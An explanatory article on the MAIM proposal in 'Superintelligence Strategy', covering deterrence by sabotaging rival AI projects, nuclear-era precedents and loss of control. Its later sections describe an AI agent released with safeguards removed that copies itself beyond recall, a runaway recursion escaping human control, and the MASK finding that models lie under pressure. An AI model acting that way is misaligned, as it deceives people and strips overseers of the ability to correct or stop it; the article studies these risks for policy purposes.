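# Mutual assured AI malfunction and the danger of uncontrolled AI

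## The proposal and the ideas it borrows

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which any state racing for dominance through artificial intelligence expects its rivals to sabotage its project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that the leading AI powers are already in something like this condition, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage, and that governments could turn it into a workable form of deterrence with some care.

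Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They posted the long "expert version" of their paper on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April; a shorter version covers the main points for general readers. The paper is intended for people who work on national security, and much of its vocabulary comes from the nuclear strategists of the 1960s.

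The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence, which includes MAIM, concerns the great powers. Nonproliferation concerns terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use capable AI to engineer a bioweapon or attack computer networks. Threats work poorly on people with no datacentres or cities to lose, so the aim is to keep them from getting such AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, governments would track high-end AI chips, stop smuggling, and guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) as they guard classified intelligence, and they would have developers build in safeguards against malicious use. Competitiveness concerns how a state should grow stronger in the meantime, such as by bringing AI into its armed forces and making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan. Critics have mostly focused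 on the deterrence part, which raises the possibility of physical strikes on datacentres.

### Superintelligence, recursion and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that beats every human only at chess or mathematics does not qualify. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, planning and persuasion, and governments worry about the research and engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including missile defences good enough to make nuclear retaliation fail. They argue that the ability to keep inventing faster than everyone else matters more than any single weapon. The 2025 paper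 calls the end point a strategic monopoly, meaning one state's complete dominance over all others, including nuclear powers. Other writers call it a "decisive strategic advantage".

It is not obvious that anyone could get so far ahead, and some critics of the proposal point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. According to the proposal, such a lead could come from intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and each generation designs the next. AI now helps human researchers, but in a recursion no human sets the pace.

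Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a thought experiment. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies of it. If speed and numbers simply multiplied, the laboratory would have the equivalent of a million researchers who never sleep. The real gain would surely be smaller, because experiments need computing power and some take time however clever the experimenter is. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and a rival that started the year a few months behind would be years behind by the end. Heads of AI companies talk in similar terms. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

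Recursion could also lead to the other danger in the paper, loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop a powerful AI system. A model that gives bad advice or crashes a server does not qualify, since its operators can still switch it off and repair it. Operators would be in a much weaker position during a recursion, because they would be supervising work on systems more capable than themselves, and they would have neither done that work nor had time to read it. This is one of several ways in which the authors think control could be lost.

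Together, these ideas lead to the proposal's central dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals' survival if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. Its rivals have a reason to interfere either way, so they do not need to know in advance which will happen.

### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at deterrence partly by ruling out alternatives. They first consider hands-off development, in which the government places no requirements on AI companies and lets them sell chips and release powerful models freely, on the theory that rules would only slow the United States in its competition with China. They consider this indefensible on security grounds, because the freedom that speeds up American firms also makes weaponizable AI available to terrorists and hostile states. The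 hands-off approach also includes no plan for loss of control.

Under a voluntary moratorium, developers or governments would halt AI work, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability such as skilled hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja object that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that without verification (ways for one state to confirm what another is doing with its AI chips and models), each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Their objection is mainly to the moratorium being voluntary, and they are open to agreements that limit AI development if someone can detect and stop violations.

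Another strategy is a national project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, often modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States would gather its best researchers and a great deal of computing power, reach superintelligence before anyone else and set the terms afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would see the project coming, since datacentres are hard to hide. China would conclude that it faced either subjugation or a catastrophic accident, and would act to prevent both.

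This last rejection matters more than the other two because the same argument supports MAIM. The claim that rivals will wreck any attempt to race for a monopoly is both a warning to Washington and a threat to Beijing. Anyone who doubts that rivals would attack has equal reason to doubt the warning and the deterrent.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter a state is to persuade it not to do something by convincing it that the act would cost more than it is worth. Theorists often write the condition as an inequality:

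chance of punishment × cost of punishment > chance of success × gain from success

All four quantities are the threatened state's own estimates. A threat adds nothing to the left-hand side if that state's leaders never hear of it or do not believe it, even if the state making it seriously intends to carry it out.

Deterrence by punishment affects that left-hand side by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Deterrence by denial affects the right-hand side by making the act likely to fail. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a car. An owner who fits a theft-prevention device and leaves nothing valuable on the seat can make a thief look for an easier target without threatening anyone.

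Sabotage of an AI project looks like denial, because it aims to keep the racing state from getting superintelligence and need not hurt it otherwise. But the proposal's ladder of possible responses runs from covert interference to broad hostilities, and the targets near the top have nothing to do with AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group chiefly concerned with loss of control, observes in *Refining MAIM* that the threat by then is one of punishment rather than denial. Under pure denial, a failed racer loses little besides money and time, so a government that values superintelligence highly enough may take the risk. Abecassis also calls the gains from superintelligence amorphous, and a government that cannot put a value on them will find it hard to say what threat would outweigh them.

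Any such threat needs a red line, the act or threshold meant to trigger the response. An army crossing a border is a good one because it is visible and nobody does it by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line for AI. They accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has too many competing definitions to shape anyone's expectations, but they deny that a red line has to be exact. Their example is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. The example is suggestive, but the absence of such attacks is weak evidence that the threat prevented them. A blackout would also be obvious to everyone, while a research programme inside a rival's datacentre might not be.

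### Mutual assured destruction and the 1972 treaty

Nuclear deterrence is the standard case of deterrence by punishment. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The ability to retaliate after a first strike is essential, because an attacker that could destroy the victim's missiles on the ground would have no retaliation to fear and a reason to strike early. Deterrence therefore requires a secure second strike, meaning forces so well protected that enough of them will survive to retaliate.

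McNamara said the United States had 1,000 missile launchers in protected underground sites, 41 submarines carrying 656 more, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers. He said the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The United States could therefore lose four out of every five alert weapons and still carry out the threat. When both sides have such forces, neither can gain by attacking first, and the result is mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined the phrase in 1962 and intended the acronym, MAD, as a criticism.

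Defences therefore become dangerous. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara listed a second aim alongside assured destruction. He called it damage limiting, which meant reducing the harm an enemy could do. Each aim is sensible by itself, but when one side limits the damage it would suffer, it weakens the other side's assured destruction. A country with a good nationwide missile shield might strike first, destroy most of its opponent's missiles and rely on the shield to stop the few left. An opponent that sees the shield being built has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire first.

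McNamara explained this in June 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). That September McNamara told an American audience that a heavy missile defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to increase their offensive forces enough to cancel it out. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech announcing a U.S. anti-missile deployment, released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1967). Moscow did not accept Washington's first proposal for strict limits on missile defence. It wanted the talks to include offensive weapons as well, according to the NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation.

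The two governments signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) on 26 May 1972. Each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory, which in effect meant remaining vulnerable to attack. Each could keep two local systems, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to the Department of State's (1972) letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, this was to prevent the beginnings of a nationwide shield. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. Each side would check the other's compliance by its own technical means, such as satellites, and both agreed not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal what they were doing. The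 treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this precedent. They reason that if vulnerability kept the nuclear peace, states should be cautious about hardening their AI projects against attack by burying, dispersing or securing them. In other respects the parallel with MAD is looser than the name suggests, and Hendrycks and Khoja call it pedagogical. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a state from gaining a capability in the first place, which they liken to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM does not depend on the victim's ability to hit back, so it has no counterpart to the submarines that would survive a nuclear strike. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations, but MAIM has the more modest aim of holding off a destabilizing race for some years, until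 states can agree on something they can verify.

A rival's victory and a rival's accident are different dangers, and the targets for sabotage depend on which one a government fears. A government that fears only domination has little reason to mind a recursion in its own laboratories or an ally's, while one that fears loss of control has to worry about every project, including its own. McNamara could count launchers and say what a nuclear attack would look like. For MAIM to work, a government would have to notice a recursion in time and be willing to act on what it saw, and its rival would have to believe it would do both before deciding whether to begin.

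## The authors' case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage is believable because a government tempted to race could work out the reasoning for itself. A state with sole control of superintelligence might escape nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on its promise to leave them alone. Those rivals have the means to wreck an AI project before it succeeds. Any government that starts such a project must therefore expect to lose it, so it has less reason to start.

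### Why rivals would interfere

A secure second strike depends chiefly on submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast interview by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), Hendrycks said that AI could undermine this capability by revealing where an enemy's submarines are and helping to track its mobile launchers. A superintelligence might also design an effective missile defence.

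McNamara's figures illustrate how imperfect tracking and an imperfect shield could together undermine deterrence. If an attacker found and destroyed four in five of the 2,200 American weapons on alert, 440 would survive, still more than the 400 needed to carry out the threat. But if the attacker also had a shield that stopped half of those, only 220 would get through.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would deliver either of these. Hendrycks argues that a government could feel safe only by betting that extra intelligence would find little military technology left to discover. A defence ministry would probably not take that bet about a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja add two more possibilities, next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, and a government would have to rule out all of them.

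The argument for MAIM concerns capabilities that would shift the balance of power between states. Superintelligence is the extreme case because it would bring so many of them at once. Some other dangerous capabilities would not provoke sabotage between great powers. Hendrycks's example is AI with expert skill in virology. A terrorist group might use it to make a bioweapon, but a superpower has little use for such a weapon, so the United States and China share an interest in keeping this kind of AI away from everyone else.

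Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even a sincere promise might be worth little, since a later government could break it when nobody was strong enough to object. A superintelligence project would also be hard to hide. According to Hendrycks, satellites would detect a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing.

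Rivals would have many targets to sabotage. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would otherwise spend on getting ahead.

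A government that accepts all this will lower its estimate of its own chances. Suppose it believes its project would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence if left alone, and that rivals would stop it nine times out of ten. Its estimated chance of success falls to 5 per cent, but the project costs as much as before. Some leaders might still think that worth the money, which is the weakness Abecassis saw in pure denial. The authors therefore need threats that go beyond the project itself.

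A state with the motive and the means to sabotage a rival might still not do it. Governments often tolerate threatening developments abroad because acting against them looks worse. The authors think superintelligence would be different because a state's survival would be at stake. Their argument depends on leaders seeing the threat that way while they can still act.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank the possible responses to such a project from mild to severe on an escalation ladder that both sides are supposed to understand. A government would try the milder responses first and go further only if the rival continued.

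Espionage, which need not damage anything, is at the bottom of the escalation ladder. A government has to know what a rival is building, and how far along it is, before it can decide whether to do more. Hendrycks thinks China hardly needs to improve its spying, because American AI companies are already "basically an open book" to it. He worries more about the US government. He imagines officials in the White House Situation Room learning that China has started a big AI project and finding that nobody knows how far along American companies are. He would like companies to report their models' capabilities to the government.

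The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly interfere with a project so that the finished AI performs badly. The authors compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so developers may blame a poor result on bad luck. This limits the diplomatic damage, but it also makes covert sabotage a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if other communication fails, a state can use early escalations to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but this only works if the rival notices them. They also argue that the victim need not know who was responsible, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss.

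An overt cyberattack might disable a datacentre's power or cooling, which the operators would soon notice. The attacker gives up some secrecy to make its objection plain, and it can avoid killing anyone if it chooses the target well.

Physical strikes on datacentres have attracted more attention than any other part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some leaders may contemplate strikes if milder measures fail, on the grounds that letting one state risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. They add that strikes are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that strikes would be "pretty needless" if states had good enough cyberattacks. Others have since discussed strikes more openly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which an Obama-era national security adviser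 calls on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

The most severe option is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs an existing escalation ladder, such as the one for conventional war. The state does not need to reach the datacentre, because it can tell its rival to stop the project or suffer harm elsewhere. This addresses the case of the leader who would gamble on a 5 per cent chance, but it also carries all the dangers of an ordinary confrontation between nuclear powers. The authors reserve it for dire circumstances, and most of their practical advice is about keeping disputes from reaching this point.

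### Why the authors think hardening fails

A state that could protect its AI project well enough would have little to fear from most of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most obvious protection, putting the datacentre deep underground. Nobody can currently defend a datacentre on the surface against hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to gain a strategic monopoly might well try this.

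The authors expect an attempt to build a datacentre underground to go badly. It would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, adding several years. It would also cost several hundred billion dollars, much of which would otherwise have gone on AI chips. Engineers have put smaller computing centres underground, but cooling the world's largest supercomputer there would be much harder. Chips also go out of date quickly, and replacing them inside a mountain would be a huge job.

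Even in an underground bunker, the project would be open to attack by hackers or by an employee working for a rival. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the bunker's construction, or they could threaten something else the state values instead of attacking the bunker.

The money is probably the weaker part of this argument. A government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme might consider several hundred billion dollars cheap. The delay matters more, because a state that spends years building underground will fall behind rivals that build on the surface. But this assumes that the rivals are racing. If MAIM worked and nobody was racing, the delay would do much less harm, and building underground might start to look attractive. The authors then have to rely on the other part of their answer, that rivals would see the construction and have the resolve to stop it.

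Hendrycks is just as sceptical about security against spies. He told an interviewer that he was not asking companies to make themselves able to keep out a state's spies. By his account, more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. He does not call them spies, but he says the Chinese government could put pressure on them through their families. He thinks that dismissing them or demanding security clearances from everyone would wreck the workforce. Security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies less competitive and, he believes, make the standoff less stable.

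This is an unusual recommendation for an American security strategist, because it means accepting that China can see much of what happens inside American laboratories. If China could not see, it would have more reason to panic. The recommendation also fits awkwardly with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, under which governments would guard model weights as they guard classified intelligence. The two are compatible only if security can stop terrorists and criminals but still let in a superpower's spies. That may be possible, since a superpower has far greater resources, but a company would find it an odd standard to aim for.

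### Measures to keep the standoff steady

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think vulnerability alone is enough. They describe what would arise by default as "unstructured preemption", in which each government attacks whenever it becomes alarmed enough and its rivals have to guess when that will be. Their proposals are meant to make attacks more predictable and less destructive, and ideally unnecessary. Some of the proposals need agreement between rivals, but a state could adopt others alone.

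A government whose datacentre is hit by a cyberattack might mistake it for the first move in a general war and respond accordingly. A clear escalation ladder would reduce this risk. If both governments already understood that a certain kind of AI project would bring a certain kind of response, the victim could recognise the attack as a response to its project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of the other's readiness, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with some deliberate ambiguity about their red lines and to clarify them through continuing talks.

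A government without good cyberattacks would have to choose between tolerating a dangerous AI project and bombing it. The authors therefore want states to get better at spying on AI projects abroad and disabling them by cyberattack. They think this greater ability to attack would make the threat of sabotage more believable and strikes less likely.

Building datacentres far from cities would limit the harm from an attack. The authors borrow the idea from nuclear strategy, where "city avoidance" meant aiming weapons at military bases and keeping missile silos away from large populations. A strike on a datacentre in a suburb could kill people who have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks points out that even a cyberattack could affect a whole city if the datacentre shared its power station. Remote datacentres would be just as easy to disable, as the authors want, but the side attacked would have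 less reason to retaliate.

Limits on chip smuggling serve deterrence as well as nonproliferation. If an extremist group or a reckless regime acquired a large stock of AI chips, even a carefully explained escalation ladder might not deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that destabilizing AI has to stay in the hands of rational actors, as nuclear weapons do under MAD. Smuggling controls would not address recklessness inside the leading companies, which Hendrycks discusses in a later work, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. A government with such people working on its most advanced systems would have to restrain them itself or rely on its rivals to do so.

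The authors also want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, even though they consider fortification hopeless, because a rumour of a hardened project could frighten a rival into acting, whether or not the project would have worked. Hendrycks and Khoja give another reason when they discuss states with weak AI programmes. They suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Fortification would then be dangerous even if it succeeded, because rivals would be left with only the severe options. If a state hardened its project anyway, and refused to negotiate or to let others see it, they think its rivals could take this as confirmation that it meant to dominate them.

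Finally, states would have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Most datacentres run chatbots, business software and the like, and a government that could not tell these from an intelligence recursion might attack all of them or none. The authors want rivals to use inspections and other means to show each other enough to avoid such mistakes. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to look for military preparations. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to let rivals look, since doing so could protect their harmless datacentres.

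A foreign intelligence agency could not tell much about an AI project from what a company calls it. Business Today (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, gave a speech in India promoting "personal superintelligence", by which he meant a digital partner that is closely tailored to its user and takes part in daily life. That sounds like a consumer service, whereas his 2025 paper used "superintelligence" for something that could overturn the balance of power. The agency would have to look at what the company's computers were doing, and the same computers can often be used for either purpose.

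Hendrycks wants governments to end the race to be first to superintelligence but let states keep competing in fields such as robotics, drones and chipmaking. He compares this with the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union still competed but had stopped trying to gain a nuclear monopoly over each other. He expects companies to go as fast as they can and does not count on them to halt voluntarily.

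### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal contains two separate claims. The descriptive claim is that great powers are already in a position where a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. The normative claim is that they should preserve this condition and make it safer. Someone could expect the sabotage but regret it, or like the idea of such a deterrent but doubt that it exists.

The descriptive claim is prominent in the paper, which has a passage headed "MAIM Is the Default". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the deterrent needs no long treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the argument mainly as a prediction that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

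In his interview, Hendrycks was more cautious about the timing. He said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already talked or thought this way. He expected officials to change their minds as they came to accept what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the view that AI is extremely powerful and may transform the economy within the decade. Schmidt was still discussing a "San Francisco consensus" in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), where the topics included a shift within the next few years towards AI that improves itself.

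The paper and the interview can be reconciled only if the claim about the present is limited to vulnerability. In 2025 the buildings, networks and supply chains of AI projects were already open to sabotage, but deterrence depends on what governments believe. If Chinese officials had never considered sabotaging an American project, and American officials had never considered that China might, then nobody was being deterred, however vulnerable the datacentres were. The paper's claim that MAIM is the default is better read as a prediction about what governments will conclude once they take superintelligence seriously.

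The normative claim is clearer in the paper's list of measures and in how the Center for AI Safety promotes the paper. On a campaign page, the Center tells policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action". If the paper's forecast is right, this recommendation requires fairly little, since states would be threatening each other's projects anyway and it would be better for them to do so predictably. The recommendation needs a much stronger defence if the forecast is wrong, because governments that followed it would be creating a threat that did not exist before.

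The authors changed their wording on sabotage. In the original executive summary, from March 2025, they wrote that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revised version, states may threaten to sabotage destabilizing projects as a deterrent. In the abstract, a bid for dominance is still met with "preventive sabotage by rivals". The Center for AI Safety's campaign page combines the two ideas by referring to the threat of preventive sabotage.

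In the original wording, rivals attack AI projects, so MAIM could mean a long series of sabotage operations. In the revised wording, they threaten attacks instead, and no datacentre is damaged if the threats succeed. The revised version also narrows the target from competing projects to destabilizing ones, which would exempt a rival's ordinary commercial work. In the paper's questions and answers, the authors deny that they are advocating attacks. But states would still have to build the means of attack and be willing to use them, or their threats would not be believable.

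Hendrycks and Khoja later described the threat as preemption against projects that states see as imminent dangers. Strategists usually distinguish preemption, which stops an attack that is about to happen, from prevention, which removes a more distant danger. Governments find preemption much easier to justify. Whether sabotaging an AI project would count as preemption depends on how close the project is to superintelligence, which a rival would often have to guess.

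### How the standoff is meant to end

The authors intend MAIM to last only until states have an arrangement they can verify better, and do not want to rule out superintelligence permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would also help states reach that point. Governments will be reluctant to let foreigners monitor their datacentres without a strong reason, but a government that fears for its AI projects might accept monitoring in exchange for other states not sabotaging them. States could then use the same ability to detect and stop violations to enforce an agreement, which the authors found a voluntary moratorium had no means of doing.

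In the paper's conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues describe what might follow. As AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade and less from confrontation, and relations improve in something like the détente of the Cold War. States could then allow an intelligence recursion to go ahead slowly under multilateral supervision. They would tolerate very little risk and would negotiate in advance how to share the benefits. No single state would own the resulting superintelligence.

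The authors would therefore eventually permit the same activity that they now propose as a red line. AI systems would still design their successors, but more slowly and with the knowledge and consent of states that would otherwise have sabotaged the project. This makes the standoff easier to accept, because a government that gives up racing has to give up only sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks also said in his interview that states might allow such a project if it were multilateral or clearly shared its benefits, though only "much later on".

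The conclusion leaves open which states would supervise the recursion and who could halt it if they disagreed about the risk. Greater wealth might not bring détente, since countries that trade heavily with each other have gone to war before. Supervision would remove the fear that one state was about to dominate the rest, but the supervisors would still have to keep control of what they were building.

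## What the proposal says about uncontrolled AI

Hendrycks and colleagues fear both that a rival will control superintelligence and that nobody will. They give these fears unequal space, and the balance varies between their texts. They discuss loss of control most fully in a survey of threats before their chapter on deterrence, where it comes third, after competition between states and terrorism. They describe three ways it could happen.

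### Three routes to losing control

The slowest route to losing control is gradual dependence on automation, which can happen without anyone being reckless. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans and pays staff to check one decision in ten. A competitor checks one in a thousand and charges its customers less, so the first bank cuts its checks too. The same thing happens in other firms, government offices and armies. After some years the automated systems are too useful to switch off, and few people understand them well enough to correct them. Humans are still formally in charge but can no longer do much with that authority.

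Somebody could also release a dangerous AI agent on purpose. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web, writing programs and spending money. A terrorist, or someone who wanted to see what would happen, might remove a capable agent's safeguards and release it on the internet. If it could copy itself to other machines and cover its own costs, the person who released it could not call it back. Governments might have to shut down large parts of the internet to get rid of it, and might decide that doing so would do too much harm. A single release could be enough, so the danger depends on the least responsible person who has access to such an agent.

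The remaining route is an intelligence recursion that the people who started it can no longer control. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in a full-throttle recursion, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this partly to the lack of human supervision, and they quote the Nobel laureate and machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on how rarely less intelligent things have controlled more intelligent ones. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of the process.

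"Might" is much weaker than "highly likely". The researchers' agreement is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not establish how probable the danger is. The word "full-throttle" also matters, because *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that states will one day allow a slow recursion under international supervision, which implies that haste accounts for much of the danger. A laboratory that tested each generation before allowing the next, and stopped whenever it found something it did not understand, would presumably run a smaller risk, though nobody has shown how much smaller.

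### A gamble that governments might accept

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would stop developing AI if they saw the danger of losing control of it. They draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the paper, the physicist Arthur Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than three in a million. A state racing for superintelligence might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, because its leaders thought that falling behind a rival would be worse.

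Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The total risk also grows with the number of states that take it. If three states each ran a project with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Countries without a project would also bear that risk.

People close to the industry give estimates in this range. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists figures of 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton, 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei. In his March 2025 interview, Hendrycks put the chance of a catastrophe, or something similarly bad for everyone, at about 50-50,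 down from the 80 per cent he would have given some years earlier.

These figures concern AI as a whole, so they do not measure the risk of any particular project. Gunitsky also objects to treating them like the odds in a lottery. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so each number reflects how confident somebody feels. This also weakens the comparison with Compton, whose colleagues could at least calculate how a nuclear explosion would behave in air. But even if the true risk were a thousand times smaller than 10 per cent, it would still be more than 30 times Compton's limit.

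The comparison helps explain why the authors do not rely on warnings. Leaders who have knowingly accepted such a gamble are unlikely to change their minds when someone describes the danger to them again. They may well have underestimated it, since the authors think a full-throttle recursion would probably end in loss of control. Deterrence can work without correcting that estimate, because leaders who think the odds are good may still hold back if they expect rivals to wreck the project.

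Hendrycks, who heads an AI safety organisation, also has little faith in companies. In the same interview he said that competitive pressure largely determines what they do, and that the safety research they publish makes little difference. He expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between the United States, China and Russia, including whether they deter one another from building superintelligence. This suggests that he values MAIM at least as much for safety as for defence.

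### Which remedies fit which route

Sabotage works best against a runaway recursion. A recursion needs many chips, probably in a few large datacentres, which a rival can damage. The attack would not make the AI safer, and the state that was attacked could repair its datacentre and try again, so sabotage only gives states time to agree on supervision.

A maiming attack would do little against an agent that someone had released on purpose, because an agent running on thousands of ordinary machines offers no single target. For this threat, the proposal relies on nonproliferation. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI chips cost $30,000 or more each, so a thousand would cost a group at least $30 million, and a government that tracked sales would have a fair chance of noticing. Guarding model weights would make theft harder. The Center for AI Safety compares the safeguards inside a model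 to the checks that stop DNA synthesis companies from supplying bioweapon makers.

These measures are weaker against people who already have access. An employee of a leading laboratory does not need to buy chips or steal a model. Hendrycks's later warning about utilitarians at AI companies concerns such employees. If a company publishes the weights of a capable model, nobody can take them back.

Hendrycks and colleagues also put their technical proposals for keeping control of AI under nonproliferation. This is an odd place for them, since a laboratory can lose control of its own recursion without supplying anything to terrorists. The proposals cover both present-day systems and a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues class research on making current AI follow instructions as a "tame" problem, meaning a technical one that engineers can define and make progress on. They class superintelligence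 as a whole as a "wicked" problem, a term the theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used for problems that keep changing and have no final solution. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their companion article for general readers in TIME, includes an explanation of the term. They conclude that no purely technical fix will be enough.

Even the tame problem was far from solved when the paper came out. The newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety announced the strategy also describes MASK, an honesty test that the Center developed with Wang's company, Scale AI. The researchers asked 30 leading models neutral factual questions to find out what each model took to be true, then pressured it to say something false. No model stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Larger models knew more but were no more honest. Telling the models always to be honest helped slightly, and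 changing their internal representations helped moderately, but neither stopped the lying. Those models are now old, but the result still shows why, in 2025, the authors would not trust a laboratory's assurance that its AI could do research unsupervised and report truthfully on what it had built.

Progress on this research would also affect the case for sabotage. If a laboratory could prove to its rivals that it would keep control of a recursion, they would still have reason to fear its power, but not a loss of control.

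The proposal says much less about gradual dependence on AI. Sabotage cannot help, because there is no project to attack. Banks, hospitals and ministries would all be dependent, and disabling them all would amount to attacking the country. Chip controls cannot help either, because the organisations that come to depend on AI are lawful customers.

The part of the strategy on competitiveness comes closest to a remedy. It includes legal rules for AI agents and policies to soften the economic disruption from automation. Hendrycks expects liability law to make companies watch their agents more closely. He also thinks it makes sense to hold an agent that acts on somebody's behalf to the standard of a reasonable person. Such rules would help with an agent that harasses people or breaks into computers, but not with one that does its work lawfully, well, and so cheaply that its owner stops employing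 anyone who could do the work instead. The bank in the example above has broken no such rule. A government that wanted to stop this growing dependence on AI would have to require human checking even where it was slower and more expensive, and would then worry about competitors abroad that did not.

*Superintelligence Strategy* adds to the pressure to give AI more control over military decisions. It recommends that armed forces adopt AI-enhanced weapons and intelligence systems, and command structures in which AI assists the commanders. It advises doing this carefully, but staying careful is difficult against a faster opponent. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target, using a system that has been right 500 times in a row, will nearly always approve. If the enemy's system does not wait for approval, somebody will propose removing the approval step to save time. Ending the race to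 superintelligence would not relieve this pressure, and might increase it, since Hendrycks wants states to go on competing in fields such as drones.

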